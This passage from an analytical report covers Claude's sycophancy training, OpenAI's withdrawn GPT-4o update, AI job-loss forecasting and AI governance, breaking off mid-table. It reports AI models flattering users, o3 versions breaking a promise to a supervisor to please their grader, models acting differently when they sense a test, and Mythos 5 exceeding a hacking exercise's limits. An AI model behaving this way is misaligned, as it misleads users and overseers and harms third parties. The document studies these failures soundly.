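The researchers identified the kinds of pushback that led Claude to flatter users, such as criticising its first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail. They used these patterns to create artificial conversations about relationships. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Claude's constitution.

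For example, a man might complain that his girlfriend forgot his birthday, and Claude might suggest asking her what happened. He replies that Claude is taking her side and lists six older grievances. Claude could then apologise and call her selfish, or it could acknowledge that he is hurt, point out that it has not heard from her, and repeat the suggestion. The grader should score the second answer higher, and training should make answers like it more likely.

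Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe *Claude's Constitution* as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude. Written principles have an advantage over users' ratings for reducing flattery, because users tend to approve of conversations that may disempower them. The constitution also calls for Claude to be honest and to preserve users' autonomy, which is harder to grade. Firmly telling someone to leave their partner would not be flattery, but it could still make the decision for them.

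To test the new models, the researchers collected real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. They gave each new model the first part of a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies. Models tend to stay consistent with their previous replies, so this makes it harder for them to stop being sycophantic.

On this test, Claude Opus 4.7 gave sycophantic relationship advice half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. A more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, also did better than earlier versions. Both improved on personal advice in general, although the new training data covered only relationships.

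In one test conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. In another test, a user wanted praise for their writing and then an estimate of their intelligence based on it. Sonnet 4.6 flattered them, while Mythos Preview said it did not have enough information to judge.

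### Why the cause of the improvement is uncertain

Anthropic changed many other things between the two models, so it does not claim that the new data caused the improvement. Claude also did better on other topics, perhaps because it learned a general lesson from the quarrels in the new data, or perhaps because some unrelated change made it less sycophantic everywhere. To find out, Anthropic could train two otherwise identical models, one with the new data and one without. This would be expensive for its largest models but feasible for small ones.

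The choice of test conversations may also favour new models. Imagine that an old model and a new one each flatter users in 10% of conversations, but not the same ones. If researchers test both only on conversations where the old model flattered users, the new one will look much better, even though it flatters users just as often.

In an earlier post about users' wellbeing, Anthropic explained that this kind of test measures whether a new model can recover from an older one's bad answers, not how often the new model goes wrong in a fresh conversation. If the halving carried over to ordinary use, roughly 565 of the 1,130 sycophantic relationship conversations would have gone better. Counting sycophantic conversations again in a new random sample would be a fairly easy way to check.

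Even a lower count would not show that relationships had suffered less damage, because the transcripts end before users talk to their partners. Anthropic cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute finding that people are very likely to follow AI advice, even when the stakes are high. Only 22% of users mentioned seeking help elsewhere, and nobody knows whom the others would have asked without Claude. Some said they used AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional.

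Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they receive advice, which would help. A stronger study would randomly assign users to the older or newer model, then ask both groups a few months later how things had turned out. Some users may have separated for good reasons by then, so researchers could not simply count break-ups as harm.

The correction also came after millions of people had used earlier versions of Claude, and a new model could not change the advice they had received. The project is therefore a better example of repairing a product than of foreseeing a side effect, although it may have protected later users.

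### What AI did and what people decided

AI did most of the repetitive work. It sorted the conversations, looked for flattery, and wrote and graded the replies used in training. Reading 38,000 conversations at two minutes each would take a person nearly 1,300 hours, and many users would not want a stranger to read about their marriage.

People decided that flattery was a harm worth measuring and what should count as flattery. They also chose to focus on relationships rather than spirituality, where the rate of flattery was higher but there were fewer cases. That choice is sensible for helping the most users, but it gives no extra weight to more severe cases. One conversation that confirms a user's belief in a divine mission could do more damage than a dozen that take the user's side in arguments about household chores.

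The division between AI and people is less clear for the constitution. Its listed authors include several Claude models and Anthropic staff, so Claude helped write the standard that another copy of Claude used to grade Claude's answers. Anthropic still decided to adopt the document and release the models trained on it.

### When Claude grades Claude

False alarms matter less here than in the disempowerment study because flattery about relationships is so common. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the honest conversations, those errors would account for less than one percentage point of the 25%.

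Claude's blind spots matter more here than in that study, because Claude also graded the training. For example, a response might praise a user's "emotional maturity" in cutting off a friend. If Claude treated that praise as kindness rather than flattery, training could encourage this kind of flattery in place of the kinds Claude detects. The measured rate could then fall even though users heard just as much flattery.

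Claude could also mistake justified agreement for flattery. A woman whose partner hits her does not need a balanced view of his side of the story, and a user who pushes back may be correcting Claude's misunderstanding. A grader with only the same transcript may not be able to tell whether agreement is justified. The researchers checked what they describe as a small subset of the classifier's results by hand, using conversations that users had given them permission to read.

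Anthropic has tested for a simpler kind of bias by asking a model to grade examples of bad behaviour, sometimes saying that Claude produced them and sometimes naming another company's model. Opus 4.7 was more lenient when the examples were labelled as Claude's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes its pre-release tests, reports that Mythos 5.1 showed the same bias, but by only 0.1 points out of 10. This small difference is reassuring about favouritism, but the test reveals little about blind spots, which do not depend on the label.

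Relationship counsellors could look for blind spots in Claude's grading by grading volunteers' conversations themselves, without knowing which model wrote the replies. A few hundred conversations would be enough to reveal a large disagreement.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

A year before Anthropic's study, OpenAI had to withdraw a sycophantic model within days. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see from early use that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's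 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a model optimized for approval can exploit the quirks of the people who rate it, producing answers that only seem better.

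OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before launching a new version, and some expert testers thought that version felt slightly off. But it did well on automated tests, users in a small trial liked it, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched it and later called the decision "the wrong call".

Human testers had noticed a problem that the measurements missed. A classifier like Anthropic's might have measured what worried them, but OpenAI would still have had to give that result more weight than users' approval. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over bad behaviour even when trial results looked good. The promise to block releases may be more useful, since a company can ignore test results as easily as it can ignore testers' concerns.

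OpenAI could act quickly because it had a better version to go back to. Anthropic's earlier models also flattered users, so Anthropic had to train a new model.

### Whether the improvement lasted

Later models seem to have kept the general improvement. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 found that, on a group of measures that includes sycophancy, the model misled users at rates similar to or lower than those of other recent models. In September, Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than previous models. That month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model's results on user wellbeing and other standard safety tests as broadly comparable to Opus 5's.

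The sycophancy scores for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 come from a broad audit in which one AI invents situations and plays the user while another scores the model's behaviour. The Mythos 5.1 audit included about 4,100 sessions on topics from fraud to weapons, mostly in English and with limited coverage of very long conversations. Neither system card has a section that repeats the April test on relationships, so a model that flatters less on average could still side too readily with a jealous boyfriend who asks for advice.

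Some models also became less pleasant to talk to. Sonnet 5 was slightly more discouraging or moralising than its predecessor, Anthropic found Opus 5 slightly more condescending than other models, and Mythos 5.1 scored worse than Mythos 5 on warmth. These changes may be unrelated to the work on flattery. But if frankness comes with a colder tone, some users may move to a chatbot that agrees with them.

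The audits also face the problem Amodei raised, that models may behave well just for a test. In one simulation, Mythos 5.1 spent many imaginary months talking to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It refused to make major decisions for the user and kept pointing them towards a therapist and people in their life. But results from a tool Anthropic used to translate the model's internal activity into words suggested that an early version was treating the conversation as a graded exercise.

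This may be happening more often. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic's tools linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum contributor cheema (2026) complains that the company barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The April test used real conversations, so it is probably less vulnerable to this problem and worth repeating with each new model.

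## Early warning of job loss: usage data, surveys and economic models

Anthropic could reduce flattery by retraining Claude to give better answers, but job loss results from AI giving good answers. If an AI reviews contracts cheaply and accurately, a law firm has a reason to hire fewer paralegals, and the developer can't remove that reason without making the product worse. Most of the response therefore has to come from employers, governments and workers, who need time to prepare.

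### From chats to occupations

Anthropic launched its Economic Index in February 2025 to track AI's effects on work through millions of anonymised conversations with Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Researchers have Claude answer set questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation was for work, study or private life, and how much Claude decided on its own (Anthropic, 2026). They also match conversations to O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks of about 800 occupations.

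If an insurance clerk pasted a customer's complaint into Claude and sent the reply unchanged, the Index would record an automated customer service task. If the clerk instead worked out the reply with Claude, it would count as augmentation, meaning that the AI helped a person who stayed involved.

In March 2026, Anthropic combined these records into a measure it calls observed exposure. A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and Claude's users often bring it to Claude at work. Automated tasks get full weight and augmented ones half, and the researchers average them by the time an occupation spends on each. If clerks spend half their time on letters that Claude writes alone, 30% on reports it helps with and 20% on phone calls it has no part in, their exposure is 65%:

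0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65

Real scores range from 75% for computer programmers to zero for cooks, lifeguards and others who make up 30% of workers. In computing and mathematical jobs, Claude covered 33% of tasks, although an earlier study had rated 94% as feasible. If that gap closed quickly in one occupation, it could be a sign of trouble well before any layoffs, but it could also mean that programmers were writing more software. A well-known study classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but a decade later employment in most of them had grown healthily.

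The data respond quickly to events. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Publication is slower, and in mid-November the Anthropic dashboard for the Index still gave 26 June as its last update.

A more basic limit is that the Index records tasks but not who used to do them. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, describes a company that decided it didn't need junior analysts because its executives could now query the database themselves with AI. The Index would record those queries as an analyst's task done with Claude's help.

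### Interviews by an AI

In April, Anthropic (2026) started a monthly survey in which Claude interviews a small random sample of its users about their work, changes in their organisation and what they expect over the next year. Official statistics count layoffs after they happen, but an employee may notice months earlier that the team has stopped replacing people who leave. Anthropic had already tested the interviewer on 1,250 professionals, and human researchers analysed the results.

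The June report linked the survey answers of about 9,700 people to how they used Claude. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, which is slightly below the normal US rate of job loss. Of those people, 38% blamed AI. Respondents were more worried about others, and over a third saw a more than 60% chance that a junior colleague would lose their job.

The survey is useful for learning what Claude's regular users fear, but it's a poor guide to what Americans in general fear. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. The survey also misses graduates who can't find a first job, unless they use Claude a lot.

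### A model of the economy in 2030

Usage data and interviews describe the present. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model how the US economy could change up to 2030. They start by multiplying the share of tasks AI can affect by how often people use AI for those tasks. For mid-2026, they estimate the share of tasks at 14%, using observed exposure, and the rate of use at 10%, based on a government survey of firms. AI therefore had a part in about 1.4% of the economy's work.

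Productivity rises in each of these tasks, which raises output. Machines take over some of the tasks entirely, and AI may also create new ones for people. If AI removes more work than it creates, employers need fewer people in what the paper calls cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62% of employment). Pay in these occupations adjusts slowly, so some workers are laid off and have to look for work elsewhere.

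How long they stay unemployed depends on how hard it is to change occupation. In past data, 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job moved into the other group, which includes builders and care workers, and 11% of job-finders from that group moved the other way. The odds of crossing were therefore 19/81, or 0.23, and 11/89, or 0.12. Multiplying the two cancels out any difference in how fast each group is hiring, and the square root gives the typical difficulty:

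√(0.23 × 0.12) ≈ 0.17

In the model, an hour spent looking for work in the other group is as effective as about ten minutes in one's own. In the most extreme scenario, this falls to less than three minutes (a ratio of 0.04) because so many people would be trying to switch groups at once.

The paper has three scenarios. The table compares the mildest and the most extreme at the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Extreme |
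|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | 4% | 30% |
| Share of those tasks that AI does alone | 50% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 15.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 11.9% |
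| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 45.2% |

The extreme scenario would require AI's share of tasks to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years. The country would then be rich enough to compensate everyone who lost out. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a yearly transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income. They add that no government has ever made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

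The most important result for an early-warning system is that tracking only unemployment could miss a large fall in pay. In the extreme scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 24% if pay barely adjusts. If pay adjusts at once, cognitive workers' unemployment is only 2.6%, but their pay is more than 42% lower than it would have been without AI.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Their model leaves out robots and recessions, including the spiral in which people who lose their jobs spend less, causing others to lose their jobs too. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, lists unresolved criticisms from outside economists. Some doubted that the exposed occupations would shrink at all, while others thought the modest scenario already understated what the data show.

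AI does less of this work than it may seem. Claude sorts conversations and conducts interviews, and it helped research and write the paper. The equations come from standard labour economics, and people chose the scenarios.

### The Iceberg Index

A 2025 project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Oak Ridge National Laboratory relies more on computing. In *The Iceberg Index*, Chopra and colleagues simulate the US workforce as 151 million software agents, each representing one worker, and compare over 32,000 skills with what thousands of AI tools can do. They found that AI use was most visible in technology jobs, which accounted for 2.2% of the value of US wages, but that AI was technically able to do work worth 11.7% of that value. This work was spread across every state, and much of it was in administration, finance and professional services.

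CNBC reported in November 2025 that Tennessee, North Carolina and Utah had helped check the simulation against their own labour data. Tennessee cited the index in its plan to prepare its workforce for AI. State officials can use the simulation to try out a policy, such as moving training money from one county to another, before they spend anything. This may help them choose where to look first. But the index measures what AI could do, so Tennessee can't use it to predict how many clerks will lose their jobs, or when.

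### The record to late 2026

In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that within one to five years, AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20%. But the following January, Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported that, in Anthropic's own data, AI was mostly helping people do their jobs.

So far, the national figures are far from what the warning described. Unemployment was 4.3% when ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026) appeared in June, and HRD America put it at 4.0% for November. According to Fortune, Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. By comparison, Korinek and colleagues found that 0.84% of cognitive workers, more than 800,000 people, become unemployed in a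 normal month.

The count of layoffs attributed to AI depends on the reasons companies choose to give. A struggling firm may prefer to blame AI, while another may keep quiet about AI's role to avoid bad publicity. The count also leaves out people who were never hired, and most of the evidence of harm now concerns them.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, Neely reports, but only two described somebody losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. One had cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found the same pattern at Anthropic itself, where junior positions made up a shrinking share of technical hiring. That share fell from nearly 30% to 9%, according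 to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The Guardian also quoted researchers who questioned Anthropic's motives shortly before its stock market listing.

Government survey data point weakly in the same direction. In its March study, Anthropic compared how unemployment changed after ChatGPT appeared in the most exposed quarter of occupations and among workers with no exposure. If unemployment rose by 0.6 points in the exposed group and 0.5 points in the unexposed group, the estimated effect of AI would be 0.1 points. The actual difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and the study could only have detected a difference of about one percentage point or more. But the monthly rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was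 only just statistically significant.

AI may not be the main cause. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, says that the US job market has cooled more since 2022 than it ever had outside a recession, and that young people suffer first when companies neither hire nor fire. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI boom hits its ‘final stages’ as Anthropic goes public* that the whole economy was adding only about 50,000 jobs a month.

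AI could also lower pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) used the Economic Index to compare occupations. They found that real wage growth had fallen by 6.7% since 2023 in occupations highly exposed to AI, but they detected no effect on employment. The fall was largest among low earners, and there was no significant effect on top earners. This is a little surprising, because exposed workers earn more than average. Something other than AI may have held down low pay in those years.

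This evidence neither confirms nor refutes Amodei's warning. The five-year period he gave runs until 2030, and the scenarios in the model of Korinek and colleagues hardly differ before the end of 2027. An unemployment rate of 4.0% in 2026 fits both the modest scenario and the early stage of the extreme one. Amodei also said only that AI "could" do this, which no outcome can contradict, whereas a stated probability would have been easier to check.

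McCrory concluded that AI had not yet raised unemployment and said this judgement was valid for 12 months, according to 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese report on his essay. He said he would change his mind if, for example, unemployment began to rise faster in jobs exposed to AI than in others. Korinek told Axios in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two should reveal how fast AI is improving and spreading, although other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

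### Who could act on a warning

Anthropic created the Anthropic Institute in 2026 to study AI's effects on society with information that only a leading developer has, and to publish what it learns. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, runs it. In a research agenda published in May, Anthropic (2026) promises more detailed and more frequent Index data so that the Institute can try to be "an early warning signal for significant change and disruption".

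A month later, Anthropic pledged $200 million for research on AI's economic effects. ABC News reports that the money will pay for trials and evaluations of promising public policies. This research could identify policies that might prevent harm, but somebody else would still have to adopt them.

In its Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) links government action mainly to the unemployment rate. At around 5%, it recommends measures such as wage insurance, tax credits for companies that keep workers and move them into different roles, and investment accounts that give everybody a stake in AI's growth. At 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits and support people entering the workforce who cannot find jobs. If unemployment rose beyond the historical record, it would consider a basic income and new taxes on AI or capital, but it does not yet recommend any of these. *How Might Fiscal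 Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) independently examines similar choices, including what each would mean for the federal debt.

Wage insurance is one such measure. Suppose a paralegal who earned $60,000 loses that job and takes one at $40,000. A scheme that covers half the gap would pay $10,000 a year for a limited time, making it easier to accept the new job quickly. US evidence suggests that such a scheme can pay for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance would not help a graduate whom no law firm hired, but other measures for the 5% stage, such as grants for training tied to particular employers, could help that graduate find different work.

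The unemployment rate is also a slow trigger. In the extreme scenario, the national rate is 11.9% at the start of 2030, when the rate for cognitive workers is close to 18%. If pay fell instead of employment, unemployment might never reach the trigger level. Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages, workforce participation and workers' share of income, but sets no thresholds for them. A threshold for hiring of people under 25 in exposed occupations would give an earlier signal, but would also produce more false alarms.

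An employer can stop hiring in a week, but during the pandemic many US states took months to set up emergency unemployment payments because their computer systems were old. Some of the money also went to the wrong people. Repairing those systems and making benefit extensions automatic would be worthwhile under any of the scenarios. The investment accounts have to start even earlier because they need years to grow.

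### Whether a seller would slow its own sales

In its agenda, the Institute also asks whether AI's spread could be slowed in one sector at a time. Central banks restrain inflation with "dials" such as interest rates. Anthropic asks whether AI companies, acting together and with governments, could have something similar, and whether the public would clearly benefit. Adoption is a sensible place to intervene because, as Korinek told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026), AI that nobody uses has no economic impact.

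A dial might be a tax on automated insurance claims, or a yearly limit on how many an insurer may process without human involvement. Slowing automation would give older claims handlers time to retire and younger ones time to retrain. Customers would wait longer for cheaper insurance, and insurers could turn to a foreign or freely downloadable model unless the rule applied to insurers directly. A central bank also has a legal mandate and a single currency to manage, while AI companies that agreed to sell less to insurers would have no such mandate and might well break competition law.

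Anthropic's framework fairly clearly implies that the company would not slow down alone. Anthropic supports government rules to manage the pace of displacement if unemployment reaches about 10%, but says they must cover the whole industry, because a firm that slows down by itself "simply cedes the market to those that do not". This is probably true, but it also suits Anthropic, which earns more as its customers automate more. Until then, Anthropic says it encourages clients to retrain people and to do more with the same staff, but this advice is not binding.

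For the most severe case, the framework expects society to rely partly on more capable AI, much as Amodei hopes that AI will help restructure markets. The framework lists unemployment levels at which governments should act, but doesn't list any at which Anthropic would act. A company could say in advance which changes in its own data would lead it to raise a price or delay a product, and it doesn't need better AI or a law to do so.

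## Whether the conditions for relying on AI are met in late 2026

Some of what Amodei hopes AI will do, such as helping to restructure markets, would give it far more influence than it has in any of the projects described so far. He hopes AI can be used against side effects, but only if people can trust it not to kill them, it is not an oppressive government's tool, and it genuinely works on their behalf. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to repeat every year, addresses many of the same concerns.

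Anthropic uses the report to assess progress towards five goals, listed on its accompanying web page, *Public Benefit Report*. The technical safety goal is for companies to be able to develop and deploy powerful AI without "severe, irreversible harms". The legal goal is for AI developers everywhere to follow safe practices and for regulation to enforce them. The goal for democracy is for democracies to lead in AI and use it to serve the public better and promote peace. The remaining goals concern prosperity and the sharing of AI's benefits.

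These goals are less demanding than Amodei's conditions in some respects. Companies could reach the safety goal while their products left millions of people lonelier, because most loneliness is reversible. The democracy goal is partly about which countries lead, but elected governments can also misuse AI. None of the goals, as worded, requires a model to serve its user when doing so would cost the company money.

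Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The report closes with commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic (2026) says the Trust's members are independent of its managers and investors and own no shares in the company. In July it announced that Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, had joined them. Outside commentary is useful, but Anthropic still chose the goals and wrote the assessment, so independent evidence should count for more.

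### The risk of catastrophe

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one of these incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic kept the "low" rating for Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

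Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains the rating. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do. If a model did have one, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The low rating for this danger therefore depends more on the belief that the flaw is absent than on an ability to contain it. Models often suspect that they are being tested, and Anthropic accepts that this may be more common than it believes.

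Other developers are uneasy too. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as an intellect that people do not fully understand and calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

If the estimate is right, the risk of catastrophe is low enough to roughly meet Amodei's condition about trust. Relying on a model for advice about side effects requires more, because a model that would never kill anyone could still give misleadingly optimistic forecasts.

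### Models that learn to please their grader

Developers train models partly by having a grader, often an automated program, score the models' answers. A model may learn to produce what the grader rewards instead of what the developers intended. As long as the two coincide, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which one it learned.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the two. Researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences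 were reversed.

The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which they had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and finishing the job. A model that followed its developers' wishes would keep the promise more often when OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, while one that followed the grader would keep it more often when the grader valued honesty.

A version from late in the training run broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two copies shows how strongly the grader's supposed preference affected the model, and it grew a great deal during training:

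Early version: 40 − 24 = 16 percentage points

Late version: 87 − 9 = 78 percentage points

The later versions also sided with the grader more often on choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code, so the result is less likely to depend on something specific to promises.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training, and all the tests involved coding, so the figures may not apply to the chatbots people use. Models can also distort the measurement. In one case, a model's written reasoning included the conclusion that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so.

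Later evidence is more encouraging. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model with thoroughly documented training, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but it suggests that the problem may not arise in every model. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. However, a model that had learned what graders reward would probably also do well on a test for cheating.

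The reliability of an AI that forecasts side effects depends a lot on how developers grade it. Comparing its forecasts with what later happened rewards honesty, but developers can't do that yet for a forecast about teenagers' friendships in 2031. Someone has to judge that forecast by how convincing it looks, and the makers of a companion app may find good news more convincing. An AI that learned to please them could be accurate on every question people can check and still wrongly predict that the app's users will be fine.

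Højmark and colleagues expect this kind of failure. They argue that models which follow the grader aim for what looks correct, so they are most likely to go wrong where supervision is missing or flawed. A good record on short-term questions would therefore be weak evidence that the same AI is honest about long-term ones.

Researchers may be able to detect the problem by examining a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that did this for Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5% of sampled episodes, it found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, even where the instructions hadn't mentioned grading and the model hadn't written anything about it. A suspicious reading from a monitor like this while an AI was making a forecast would be a good reason to re-examine the forecast, but a clean reading would not prove that the AI was being honest.

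### Government pressure and missing laws

Amodei's condition about oppressive governments applies to every country, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that pressure can arise even in a democracy. According to the technology news site The Next Web, Anthropic wanted assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

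A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

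None of this makes the US government oppressive. A company sued it and won in one court, which is evidence that the checks on its power still work. It is also reasonable to think that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how its armed forces operate. But if a government can penalise a developer for insisting on limits, other developers have a reason to drop theirs before anyone asks. AI could therefore become less protected against misuse without any dramatic change of government.

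Amodei had warned in June that a fully automated drone army would carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse, and he wants the law to make autonomous weapons accountable to courts, legislatures and senior human overseers. He also warned that AI could infer the most private details of every citizen's life from information that is already widely available. A government could use a system that detects loneliness to learn such details.

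The transparency laws that Anthropic helped pass in California, New York and Illinois do not set a standard that a model must meet. According to the AI policy publication Transformer, as of 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would go further, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

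The proposals differ in how strict they are. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. That liability probably wouldn't help people who become dependent on a companion app, because they are customers rather than third parties.

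A power to block models also needs limits, since a government could use it against a developer it was already in dispute with. Amodei wants the law to include protections against political favouritism. Until Congress passes such a law, people in the United States have to rely on general constitutional rights, state laws and companies' willingness to resist.

### Whose interests a commercial model serves

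A commercial model affects several parties with different interests. The makers of a companion app may rent a model from a larger developer and instruct it to keep conversations going. The user wants immediate comfort but also wants to have friends in the long term. The developer and the app's makers both want income, but the model behaviour that earns money for one doesn't always earn it for the other.

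Pricing can create conflicting incentives over how long a user stays in an app. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million tokens the model writes. If a user reads 20,000 tokens in an evening, the app pays Anthropic 80 cents, so Anthropic earns more the longer the user stays. An app that charges a flat monthly fee would save money if the user logged off early, but it still needs the user to feel attached enough to renew.

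Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests with the public's interest. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Musk, they could hardly have refused such a high price. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the public's interest as well.

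This makes it easier for Anthropic's directors to give up some profit, but it sets no rule for when they must. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks the real test will come when serving the public becomes costly. She also wonders whether competition from Chinese models with fewer restrictions will lead American companies to relax their own.

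In October 2026, Anthropic promised to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if stockholders approved (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board could add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. One possible use of the fund is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts, which would remedy a side effect after it had occurred. The fund would be largest if Anthropic sold a great deal of AI.

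Americans seem unconvinced that AI companies will put the public's interests first. In a survey by Anthropic, only 15% said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm, and 44% chose putting safety before growth.

Users' ratings cannot show whether a model serves them, because people tend to approve of conversations that may disempower them. This condition is probably the furthest from being met. Evaluators are at least working on catastrophic risk, and courts on government power, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model serves its users' long-term interests.

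### Uses that people can check

The conditions matter much less when people can check what an AI produces, and mathematics is the extreme case. Anthropic reports that its 5.2 models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to write it in a form that a computer can verify step by step. Mathematicians can rely on such a proof even if they do not trust the model.

A project in Burkina Faso comes closer to spotting social harm. Anthropic reports that a team with the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. These showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The team is now investigating the difference. Claude may have misread some registers, but people can check the figures against the originals before they change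 anything.

Uses of AI against side effects range from those that are as easy to check as this to some that people cannot check at all:

| Use of AI | How people could check it | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
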